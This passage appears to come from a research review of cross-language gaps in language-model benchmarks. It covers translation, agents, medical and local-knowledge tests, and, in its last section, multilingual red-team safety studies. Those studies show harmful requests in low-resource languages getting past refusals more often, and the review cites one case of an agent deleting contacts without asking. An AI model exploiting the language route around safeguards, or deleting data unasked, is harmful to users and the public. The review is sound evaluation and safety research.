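Occasionally the content has the opposite effect. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which kind of ocean Columbus sailed in a nursery rhyme. In English the answer, "blue", rhymes with "1492", but there is no rhyme to help in Latvian or in Giriama, a Kenyan language.

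The choice of questions also affects how models rank. *Global MMLU* ranked 14 models on all the labelled questions and again on each subset. The culturally neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, and the culturally sensitive ones produced 5.7. The difference was smaller in mid-resource languages (3.7 against 4.7). Part of the difference between the subsets is probably unrelated to culture. The sensitive subset is less than half the size of the neutral one, so chance affects its rankings more, and 56 percent of its questions are from the humanities, compared with 10 percent of the neutral ones.

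A more direct check is to compare translated tests with tests written in the language itself. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) did this for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using machine-translated MMLU as the translated test. Model rankings on Swedish MMLU were close to those on Swedish entrance and licensing exams (a rank correlation of 0.89), but much less close to those on a test of knowledge about Swedish people and events (0.51). When model size and reading ability were accounted for, the translated score did not significantly improve predictions of that local knowledge. The local-knowledge test was also the only one with open-ended answers, which may explain some of the difference.

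### How many questions it takes to detect a one-point gap

When a model answers the same questions in English and Bengali, only the questions it gets right in one language and wrong in the other contribute to the gap. Call the share it gets right only in English *b* and the share it gets right only in Bengali *c*, so that the gap is *b* − *c*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of paired differences, which for right-or-wrong questions becomes:

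SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Here *n* is the number of questions. Suppose a model scores 95 in English and 94 in Bengali, with *b* at 3 percent and *c* at 2 percent. On 14,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0499 / 14,000), or 0.19 points, and the 95 percent margin is about 0.4 points either way.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the test needs

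n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0499 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900 questions.

The result depends heavily on how often the model answers a question correctly in only one of the two languages, which is 5 percent of the time in this example. Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models, from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), gives nearly the same variance at this accuracy. But on *JMMMU* (2024), a test with images, GPT-4o got 28.6 percent of the shared questions right in only one language, even though its English and Japanese scores on them differed by only 0.3 percent. At that rate, detecting a one-point gap would take more than 22,000 questions.

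The table uses the same calculation to show the smallest gap, in points, that a test of each length can detect four times out of five.

| Test | Questions per language | 5% disagreement | 28.6% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 250 | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 400 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| BELEBELE | 900 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| MMMLU | about 14,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

If anything, the MGSM row understates the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that standard formulas give too little uncertainty for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

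Asking each question several times reduces the noise in a score, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. In a 198-question example from Miller, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Pooling languages reduces noise less than adding the same number of new questions would. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems translated into ten languages, and accounting for this overlap raised the standard error in Miller's data from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

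### What to do with a published score

A forecaster can start with a language in which nobody expects a gap, such as French. If French trails English by ten points, the test or the scoring is probably flawed, and the Telugu score from the same test needs checking before use. A good French result doesn't show that the Telugu translation is sound, because it may well be worse than the French one.

The next step is to convert the scores to odds or error rates, with an allowance for wrong answer keys. Otherwise, a gap that shrinks only because scores are nearing the maximum could be mistaken for progress. The margin of error should cover translation errors as well as chance. On an exam with 14,000 questions, chance contributes about 0.4 points, and bad translations could easily contribute a full point, so a gap of less than a point can't establish either parity or a shortfall.

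Scores from before and after a correction to the test don't belong on the same trend line. Correcting the test cut GPT-5's measured French gap by more than 16 points, with no change to the model. Scores from before and after Anthropic's 2026 switch to corrected translations should also be kept separate, though the effect there was probably much smaller.

Recalculating a score can't remove the effects of contamination or English-centred content. Evaluators can only narrow the claim or use newer questions and questions originally written in the language. Fable 5.2's Bengali score is good evidence of its grasp of exam knowledge that has long been available in English, but weak evidence of how useful it would be to a lawyer in Dhaka.

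## Does parity hold on harder tasks and on tests written in the language?

The exam on which Claude Fable 5.2 has almost reached parity is multiple choice, with four options per question, and mostly covers facts that are common in English text. Several studies from 2026 test models on harder or more practical work, such as translating, reading articles, answering medical questions and running errands as an agent, and another uses questions from local exams. The newest models in these studies came out around June 2026, about five months before Fable 5.2, so today's gaps may be smaller.

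### Translation and grammar

A translation test shows whether a model can both read and write a language. Grading the test is difficult because a judge of Tamil translations has to know Tamil well, and a model acting as judge may not. Round-trip translation avoids this problem. The model translates an English text into Tamil and then translates the result back into English, and the judge compares the two English texts. If the meaning has changed, the model made a mistake in at least one direction.

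*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) ran this test on 53 models in 29 languages. Three judge models from different companies scored how much meaning survived, and the paper converts their scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The results below are for the harder half of the 100 source texts. Professional linguists also scored 300 of the round trips, and the judges agreed with them about as closely as the linguists agreed with one another.

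Between the earliest models (May 2024) and the latest (June 2026), the average score for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the high-resource average rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group. These low-resource results are weak evidence about mid-resource languages, because only one of the ten languages, Tagalog, has more than 25 million speakers, and the rest include Fijian and Quechua. Thai, Tamil, Nepali and Indonesian are in a middle group.

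The published scores allow a rough estimate for that middle group. GPT-4o, from May 2024, averaged 0.83 in nine high-resource languages and 0.55 in the other 20. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, averaged 0.89 and 0.79 with its reasoning set to high, so the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 averages only 0.70 in the 20 languages, so reasoning accounts for more than a third of the gain there. If GPT-5.5 is one of the models that reach 0.74 in the low-resource group, its average in the middle group must be about 0.83, or 0.06 below the high-resource languages. Khmer, which has far less web text than Thai or Indonesian, probably lowers that average.

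Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, made the task harder by translating each of 200 texts through four languages and then back into English. A judge model scored each result out of 100, deducting points for errors (25 for a complete loss of meaning), and a text passed if it scored at least 80. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed.

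| Languages in the chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three high-resource chains, average | 97.0 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash's gap on the South Asian chain is within the margin of error, and its gap on the Southeast Asian chain is borderline. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B has no gap on either. This is good evidence of parity with high-resource languages in preserving meaning, at least for these two models and the large Asian languages. Qwen3.5-397B matches Gemma on the high-resource chains but is clearly weaker on the Asian ones.

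The African chain is harder to interpret because nobody can tell from the final English text whether the meaning was lost in Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. Swahili has the most speakers of the three, so I would not be surprised if most of the losses came later in the chain.

Round trips also miss some faults, because a stiff or overly formal Bengali sentence can return to English with its meaning intact. A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that a Bengali reader would like the translation. Informal writing is the weak point even in English-to-English comparison, where Gemini 3 Flash passed 80 percent of the slang and colloquial texts, against 87 percent overall.

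Burkert and colleagues also tested grammar in 30 languages. For each language, linguists wrote sentences, half of them with a grammatical error, and models had to say whether each sentence contained one. The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five models had misjudged, and the final selection favoured the hardest of these. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36, and the median model scored about 0. On ordinary errors, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

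The grammar scores can't establish a gap between languages, because each language was tested on different sentences. The scores also don't follow the amount of text available in each language. Nearly all models were at or below chance in Tagalog and Khmer, but also in Japanese and Polish, while most did better than chance in Nepali, Indonesian and Kinyarwanda. The test does show that models tend to miss errors. On average, they flagged only 44 percent of the faulty sentences, which is a reason not to rely on them to proofread a contract in any of these languages.

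### Reading an article

In da Silva and Eicher's reading study, models read translated articles and answered in English. Their scores averaged 0.077 lower across 16 languages than with English articles, and 0.061 lower in Portuguese, the high-resource comparison. About four fifths of the average loss therefore occurs even in a high-resource language. The remaining 0.016 is 4 percent of the Portuguese score, and the 16 languages include some with very little text, such as Fon.

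Part of the loss may come from the scoring. The main measure counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer in English. A model that has read the English article can copy its wording, while one that has read the Portuguese version has to find its own English words and may lose points for a correct paraphrase. This would also explain why the largest losses came on questions about facts stated outright in the article or spread across it, rather than on those that required the deepest interpretation.

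Other checks suggest that some of the loss is real. When they had a preference between two answers, human raters who didn't know which language a model had read chose the one based on the higher-resource language 61.6 percent of the time, though they often disagreed with one another when rating individual answers. The loss was slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended, so memorised English articles are unlikely to explain it. It was also twice as large (0.152) on questions people had written as on questions generated for the study.

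### Medical questions

*HealMed* (2026) is a test of 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages. Some are multiple-choice exam questions, some ask whether one clinical statement follows from another, and some require a written answer. Two medical experts checked every translation. On the first two types, which have fixed answers, the 14 models lost the following numbers of points relative to English, on average:

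| Language | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

Averaged across all the models, Thai scores level with Japanese and Chinese, which have far more text. Swahili scores much lower, and Zulu, which is closer to a low-resource language, scores lower still. But these averages mix frontier models with much weaker ones, including small models specialised in medicine. The five proprietary models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower on Thai, Swahili and Zulu than on the other six languages. All five averaged at least 79 percent across those three languages, while no other model averaged more than 60.

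Those figures also limit how far behind the proprietary models can be in Swahili. Even if the model with the 1.9-point gap did as well in Thai and Zulu as in the higher-resource languages, so that the whole gap came from Swahili, it would be only 5.7 points behind there.

Written answers followed the same pattern. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. All eight open-weight and medical models scored lower in the lower-resource languages. Across these ten models, the judge found problems with medical terms in half of the Swahili answers, and 17 percent were partly or wholly in the wrong language. A clinic in Tanzania that uses a specialised medical model could easily get worse advice than a general frontier model would give.

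The expert review also showed how uncertain small gaps are. Replacing the machine translations with the corrected ones raised or lowered scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, almost as much as Thai's entire loss, and 3.8 points in Swahili.

### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using software, for example by finding an event in a calendar and emailing its guests. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents on a simulated phone, in English and ten other languages. Each language has 640 tasks, divided equally among searching for information, carrying out instructions, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests.

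Gemma 4 31B translated the instructions, the contents of the phone and the expected answers, and nobody edited the full set by hand. A program checked the agent's actions against a list of required ones, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded free text such as emails. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the 11 languages, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.7, single attempt | Claude Opus 4.7, at least one of three | GPT-5.4, at least one of three |
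|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.3 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Spanish | 64.0 | 79.4 | 60.3 |
| Indonesian | 61.1 | 76.0 | 60.5 |
| Turkish | 56.2 | 74.9 | 59.9 |
| German | 56.1 | 71.4 | 60.9 |
| Hindi | 53.2 | 72.6 | 55.9 |
| Japanese | 53.2 | 69.5 | 51.4 |

No language in the test is at parity with English, but the mid-resource languages aren't clearly worse than the high-resource ones. Claude did better in Indonesian than in German, and about as well in Hindi as in Japanese. The test doesn't include Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba, so it doesn't show whether agents do much worse in languages with less text than Hindi.

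The researchers also estimated how much of Claude's gap came from its own mistakes. They had a model diagnose a sample of failed runs, and human reviewers agreed with 91 percent of the diagnoses they checked. By this estimate, Claude's mistakes caused 55 percent of the gap, translation errors 35 percent and grading errors 10 percent. The average drop on a single attempt was 14 points, so about 8 of those points would be due to Claude's mistakes.

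Some of the translation errors are simple. One task asks about events whose titles begin with a certain word, but "titles" was translated as job titles in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, so the agent searched for the wrong thing. Another task asks the agent to delete "my contact" in the United States when the phone has two. In English, the agent can tell from the singular that something is wrong, and it asks which one to delete. In Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese, where nouns don't have to mark the plural, the agent deleted both. The researchers count this as a translation error, but real users write such sentences too, and deleting things without asking is a problem whatever the cause.

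In a small check with one model and three languages, longer thinking didn't remove the gap. Open-weight models generally lost more outside English. Gemma 4 31B succeeded at least once in 63 percent of the tasks in English, 57 percent in Indonesian and 42 percent in Hindi.

### Is the gap larger on harder tasks?

The gap is 14 points for agents but one point on exams, perhaps because hard tasks expose a weakness that easy ones don't. The handicap could also be the same on both, but look smaller on exams because scores there are closer to the ceiling. The odds ratio, which is the odds of success in another language divided by the odds in English, helps to separate these explanations. It equals 1 at parity, and a constant handicap leaves it unchanged however hard the task is.

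Claude Opus 4.7's results allow a neat comparison, because the same attempts can be held to three standards:

| Standard of success | English | Average of ten languages | Relative score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three attempts | 82.7 | 73.6 | 89 | 0.58 |
| A single attempt | 71.3 | 57.3 | 80 | 0.54 |
| All three attempts | 57.4 | 39.9 | 70 | 0.49 |

As the standard gets stricter, the relative score falls from 89 to 70, but the odds ratio falls only slightly. Most of the apparent deterioration comes from scores being further below 100 percent. The drop still matters to users who need a reliable agent. In Hindi, Claude succeeded on all three attempts in only 33 percent of the tasks (last row).

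Caciolai and colleagues ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and found that the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the weakest model to 12.7 for the strongest. They conclude that larger models don't close the gap. That is right, but by the same calculation, larger models don't meaningfully widen it either. The weakest model succeeded in about 18 percent of English tasks and 10 percent of the others, and the strongest in about 32 and 19 percent, so the odds ratio is 0.5 in both cases. When the odds ratio stays constant, the gap in points grows as scores rise from near zero and shrinks as they approach 100 percent.

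The kind of task seems to matter more than its difficulty. Search was the easiest of the four tasks for Claude in English, with 95.6 percent success in at least one of three attempts, but it had the worst odds ratio (0.22). Adapting to changes was harder, at 75.6 percent, but had almost no gap, with a ratio of 0.87. Mistranslated search terms probably explain part of the gap in search. In the reading study, too, the largest losses weren't on the questions that needed the most interpretation.

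A constant handicap would also reconcile the agent results with the exam results. Suppose again that Fable 5.2 scores 95 percent in English and 94.2 in Bengali. Taken at face value, those scores give an odds ratio of 0.85, which would produce a gap of only 4 points on a task where the model succeeds half the time in English. But if 4 percent of the exam's answer keys are wrong, the true scores are 99 and 98.2, the ratio is 0.55, and the gap on the harder task would be about 14 points. The exam scores would be the same in both cases, so near-parity on the exam is compatible with a substantial gap on harder work. Only tests with more headroom can show which case applies to the newest models.

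### Local knowledge

Apart from the grammar test, all the tests above start from English material. Native tests take their questions from the places where people speak the language. Two of the better known are INCLUDE, which draws on local exams in many countries, and MILU, which covers Indian languages. A low score on a native Bengali test can mean that the model reads Bengali poorly, or that it reads Bengali well but doesn't know the answer.

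In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Nepali. One set of questions came from Global-MMLU and needed no local knowledge. The other came from INCLUDE, MILU and similar tests, and native speakers kept only questions specific to the local culture. Models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

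On general questions, any shortfall in Bengali should reflect a weaker command of the language. On local questions, the shortfall reflects that same weakness, minus any advantage from asking in the language in which people usually write about the subject. The difference between the two shortfalls is therefore that advantage. Zhang and colleagues measure both shortfalls in log-odds, using a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, so their results convert directly into odds ratios. The table applies them to a model that scores 70 percent in English on both sets of questions.

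| Languages | General questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 41 | 64 |
| Bengali, Greek | 47 | 64 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 52 | 69 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 58 | 74 |

On general questions, this model would score 29 points lower in Telugu or Nepali than in English. On local questions, it would score only 6 points lower in those two languages, and it would do better in the languages with the most text than in English. The local-language advantage was positive for 98 percent of model-language pairs, and it was no smaller for languages with less text.

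The gaps on general questions are much larger than those of frontier models because most of the 80 models are open-weight, many are small, and none of the open-weight ones could reason before answering. The local advantage was easier to see in the four proprietary models because it appeared in their raw scores. So as models improve in Bengali, asking about Bangladesh in Bengali may well become better than asking in English.

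Translation errors and contamination are other possible explanations for the advantage. The general questions were translated from English into Bengali and the local ones from Bengali into English, so translation errors lower Bengali scores on the general set and English scores on the local set. Both effects inflate the result. However, native speakers rejected poor translations of the local questions, and ordinary translation errors would probably account for only a small part of so large a difference. Contamination is a more serious concern because models are more likely to have been trained on an old exam question in its original language, which would help English on the general set and Bengali on the local one.

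Skorobogat and colleagues sorted the INCLUDE errors of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by hand. They found that over 96 percent of its errors in Bengali came from missing or wrong facts, and that it rarely misread the question. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute weak results in local languages largely to a poor command of the language. Both findings can be true, because Qwen3-235B is a large model that had time to reason, mostly in English, while many of the 80 models are much worse at reading the languages. For strong models, missing facts are probably now the main obstacle.

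Parity between languages doesn't measure gaps in a model's local knowledge. A model that knows nothing about land registration in Bangladesh will answer questions about it equally badly in Bengali and English, so the gap between the two languages will be zero. To find out whether a Bangladeshi user is as well served as an American one, researchers would have to compare the model's performance on questions about Bangladesh in Bengali with its performance on equally difficult questions about the United States in English, and there is no simple way to decide which questions are equally difficult.

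## Do models refuse harmful requests equally well in every language?

For plain harmful requests, the answer now depends mostly on the model. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of late 2025 were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in languages with far more text, while some open-weight models, most of them small, were much less safe in those three languages. In 2023, even the best model had a large safety gap between languages.

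### The gap in 2023

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 315 harmful English requests, 15 of them from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection by Anthropic. Native speakers translated the requests into nine languages. The researchers gave every version to ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, machine-translated the answers into English, and had GPT-4 label each one as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the unsafe response rates in percent.

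| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9 | 10.2 |

The best-known result is that unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (the last and second rows of the table). GPT-4's unsafe rate in low-resource languages was about 11 times its rate in English, but that ratio rests on only three unsafe answers in English. Bengali and Swahili count as low-resource because they make up a small share of web text, although each has tens of millions of speakers or more. Bengali had especially high unsafe rates, at 28.3 percent for ChatGPT and 12.7 percent for GPT-4. In the group that includes Thai, GPT-4 was nearly as safe as in the high-resource group.

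GPT-4 answered 27 percent of the requests unsafely in at least one of the nine languages. This is the more relevant figure when an attacker can choose the language.

Deng and colleagues, who blamed English-centred safety training, also tested a remedy. They had ChatGPT write safety examples in several languages, then trained it further on them. Its average rate of unsafe responses outside English fell from 10.2 percent to about 4 percent, though it also became somewhat less useful. Such a large drop from a simple intervention supports their explanation.

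### Newer models on the same requests

In 2026, *ROK-FORTRESS* repeated the test with 13 newer models. Overall, 24.5 percent of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2 percent in high-resource languages, which now included English. The paper's text gives no rate for medium-resource languages. The table shows each model's unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus its rate in high-resource ones, in percentage points.

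| Model | Developer | Open weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | yes | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | yes | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | yes | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | no | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | yes | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | no | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | yes | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | no | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | no | −0.3 |
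| o4-mini | OpenAI | no | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | yes | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | yes | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | yes | −1.5 |

The top three models account for the entire overall difference. The other ten have an average gap of −0.2 points. Two of the three are small models from 2024, although the paper describes all 13 as releases of 2025 and 2026. Four large open-weight models have no gap in the expected direction, so open weights alone don't explain the failures.

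The OpenAI and Anthropic models have gaps within 1 percent, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is +2.8 points, even though all frontier models from the three companies are within 1 percent according to the paper's summary. It is unclear whether Gemini's gap is real, because the comparison uses only 945 requests in the low-resource languages and 1,260 in the high-resource ones (315 per language). The gap is larger than the margin of error if Gemini's unsafe rate is around 10 percent, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points, but not if the rate is around 22 percent, which gives about 3.5. The near-zero results are uncertain too, and GPT-5.2 could have a true gap of a point or so in either direction.

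The statistics in the paper also have problems. It reports a p-value of 0.24 for the overall difference, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. But it also reports 81,900 answers, of which about 57,000 would be in the two groups. With that many independent answers, the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.232 × 0.768 × (1/32,760 + 1/24,570)] ≈ 0.0036, or 0.36 points.

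A difference of 2.3 points is more than six times that, so the p-value should be far below one in a million. A p-value of 0.24 fits about 2,200 observations, close to 315 requests times seven languages. So the test probably counted each request in each language as one observation, combining the answers of all 13 models.

The paper has two other inconsistencies. Thirteen models answering 3,150 prompts would give 40,950 answers, but the paper reports twice that many and doesn't explain why. It also marks Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 points as statistically significant but not Llama 3.1 8B's gap of +17.4 points, which is at least eight standard errors from zero. The gaps may still be right, but the significance tests don't help in judging them.

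### Separating the model, the language and the request

When a model gives an unsafe answer in Swahili, the model may be unsafe in every language, Swahili may be hard for every model, or that one request may have a bad translation. An unsafe response rate mixes these causes together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

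P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 percent, and 3 becomes 95 percent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | how safe the model is in general | model |
| δ | how much safer or less safe it is in this language | model and language |
| β | how hard the request is to handle safely | request |
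| γ | how much harder the language is for all models | language |
| τ | the extra difficulty of this request in this language | request and language |
| α | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. For a hypothetical model with θ = 1 and a hypothetical request with β = −0.5 and α = 2, the square bracket equals 1.5 in English, and σ(3) gives a 95 percent chance of a safe answer. If the model is slightly less safe in Swahili (δ = −0.3) and the language is slightly harder for every model (γ = 0.2), the bracket falls to 1 and the chance of a safe answer falls to 88 percent. If this particular request is also harder to answer safely in Swahili (τ = 1), the bracket falls to zero and the chance to 50 percent.

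The data alone can't determine all these values, because raising γ for Swahili has the same effect as raising τ for every Swahili request. The researchers therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small. In simulations, this selection method usually worked well but failed when half of all requests were harder outside English. The estimates of τ are therefore less certain than those of a model's general safety.

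The study covered 16 models from five companies, mostly cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran most of the models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded each answer as safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers and agreed with its grades 93 and 97 percent of the time.

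### Models that are least safe in English

Average unsafe rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 percent. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, in line with the 2023 results. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five.

The 22 configurations aren't independent, because the same model behaves much the same at different settings. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on another test, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight fewer of them were from Grok and eight more were from GPT than on MultiJail. The reversal therefore appears on both tests, though which models show it depends partly on the test.

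One possible explanation is that Grok didn't understand the requests in other languages and so couldn't give a harmful answer. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers in which Grok said it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation, or wrote something unrelated because of a language barrier. They removed those answers, along with any that the company's systems had blocked, and recalculated the rates. All figures are percentages.

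| Language | Unsafe rate | Answers showing incomprehension | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

The correction hardly changes the result. The check would miss cases where a model misread a harmful request as harmless and answered the harmless version. However, the researchers read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the other language, so misreading is unlikely to be the main explanation. They have not confirmed why the reversal happens.

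Grok's unsafe rate is lower in Bengali than in English, but it is still almost twice the highest average of any GPT configuration (6.6 percent), so the lower rate doesn't make Grok a safe choice for Bengali speakers. A model can have equal unsafe rates across languages, or even lower ones outside English, and still have poor safety in all of them.

The analysis also found translation errors in MultiJail. The largest values of τ came from a request about stealing a car that had been mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up. If a model answers the harmless version and the grader still marks the answer as unsafe, the gap looks larger than it is. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 106 of 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations (11 percent). But translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, so bad translations account for some extreme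 cases but not the general pattern.

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Such requests can make the relative gap between languages look smaller. If the graders in *ROK-FORTRESS* counted any answer to these 45 as unsafe, and every model answered all of them in every language, they would add 14.3 points to both overall rates. Subtracting those points would leave rates of 10.2 percent for low-resource languages and 7.9 percent for high-resource ones. The low-resource rate would then be 1.3 times the high-resource rate instead of 1.1 times, though the gap in points would stay the same.

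After adjusting for the general difficulty of each language, 44 percent of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, including Bengali and Thai, the share was between 17 and 27 percent. The hardest cases were more often about theft or weapons than about discrimination. In the low-resource languages, models more often answered the same request safely on one attempt and unsafely on another, so a test that asks each question only once is less reliable in the languages where a gap is most likely.

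Results for one company's models only imperfectly predict results for another's. When the researchers left out one company and predicted its models' answers, their formula did slightly worse than a simple table of how often the other companies' models had failed on the same request in the same language.

### Larger gaps in small open-weight models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open-weight models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The high-resource group has ten languages, including English. The medium-resource group includes Hindi and Thai, and the low-resource group consists of Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

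| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused an average of 78.9 percent of harmful requests in the medium-resource group, so most of the drop in refusals occurs in languages with very little text. In the low-resource group, they refused less than 10 percent of harmless requests, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. The automated grader tended to count too many answers as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower.

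Two of these models were also in the MultiJail replication, where their gaps were much smaller. Gemma 2 9B refused 24 points less often in this study's low-resource languages, but its unsafe rate on MultiJail rose by only 0.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B refused 51 points less often, and its unsafe rate rose by 17.4 points. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference, because Amharic, Khmer and Sinhala have far fewer speakers and less training text than Bengali. The scoring also matters, because a garbled answer in Khmer isn't a refusal but may not be harmful either. Refusal rates can therefore exaggerate the danger in languages that a model writes badly.

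In *LSR* (2026), refusals also fell, from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages. The requests use framings that a native speaker might choose, so some of the drop may come from the framing rather than the language.

Larger open-weight models did better in a joint test by government bodies from Singapore, Kenya and seven other jurisdictions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report results for Gemma 2 27B and a version of Mistral Large in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Human reviewers made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to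 31 points in one category of harm, so the choice of model can matter more than the language.

Safeguards were weakest against requests designed to get around them, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these requests. Equal performance across languages on plain requests therefore doesn't show that a model resists determined attackers equally well in each language. But most models in *ROK-FORTRESS* gave less harmful answers to such requests in Korean than in English.

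The joint test also gives a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on automated grading. The grading model disagreed with human reviewers on 15 percent of the answers in Telugu, 18.9 percent in Japanese and 8.3 percent in French. Its most common error was to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Such errors could hide a gap of several points. GPT-5.2 seems to be a better grader, but Zhang and colleagues had people check only 30 answers per language, and agreement was lower in Bengali and Javanese than in English.

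### Why a model may fail to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it has either failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues looked inside their three models to find out which was happening.

At each stage of processing, a model represents a request as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that points from harmless towards harmful. A new request *x* with activations *h*(*x*) then has a harmfulness score:

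s(x) = h(x) · v

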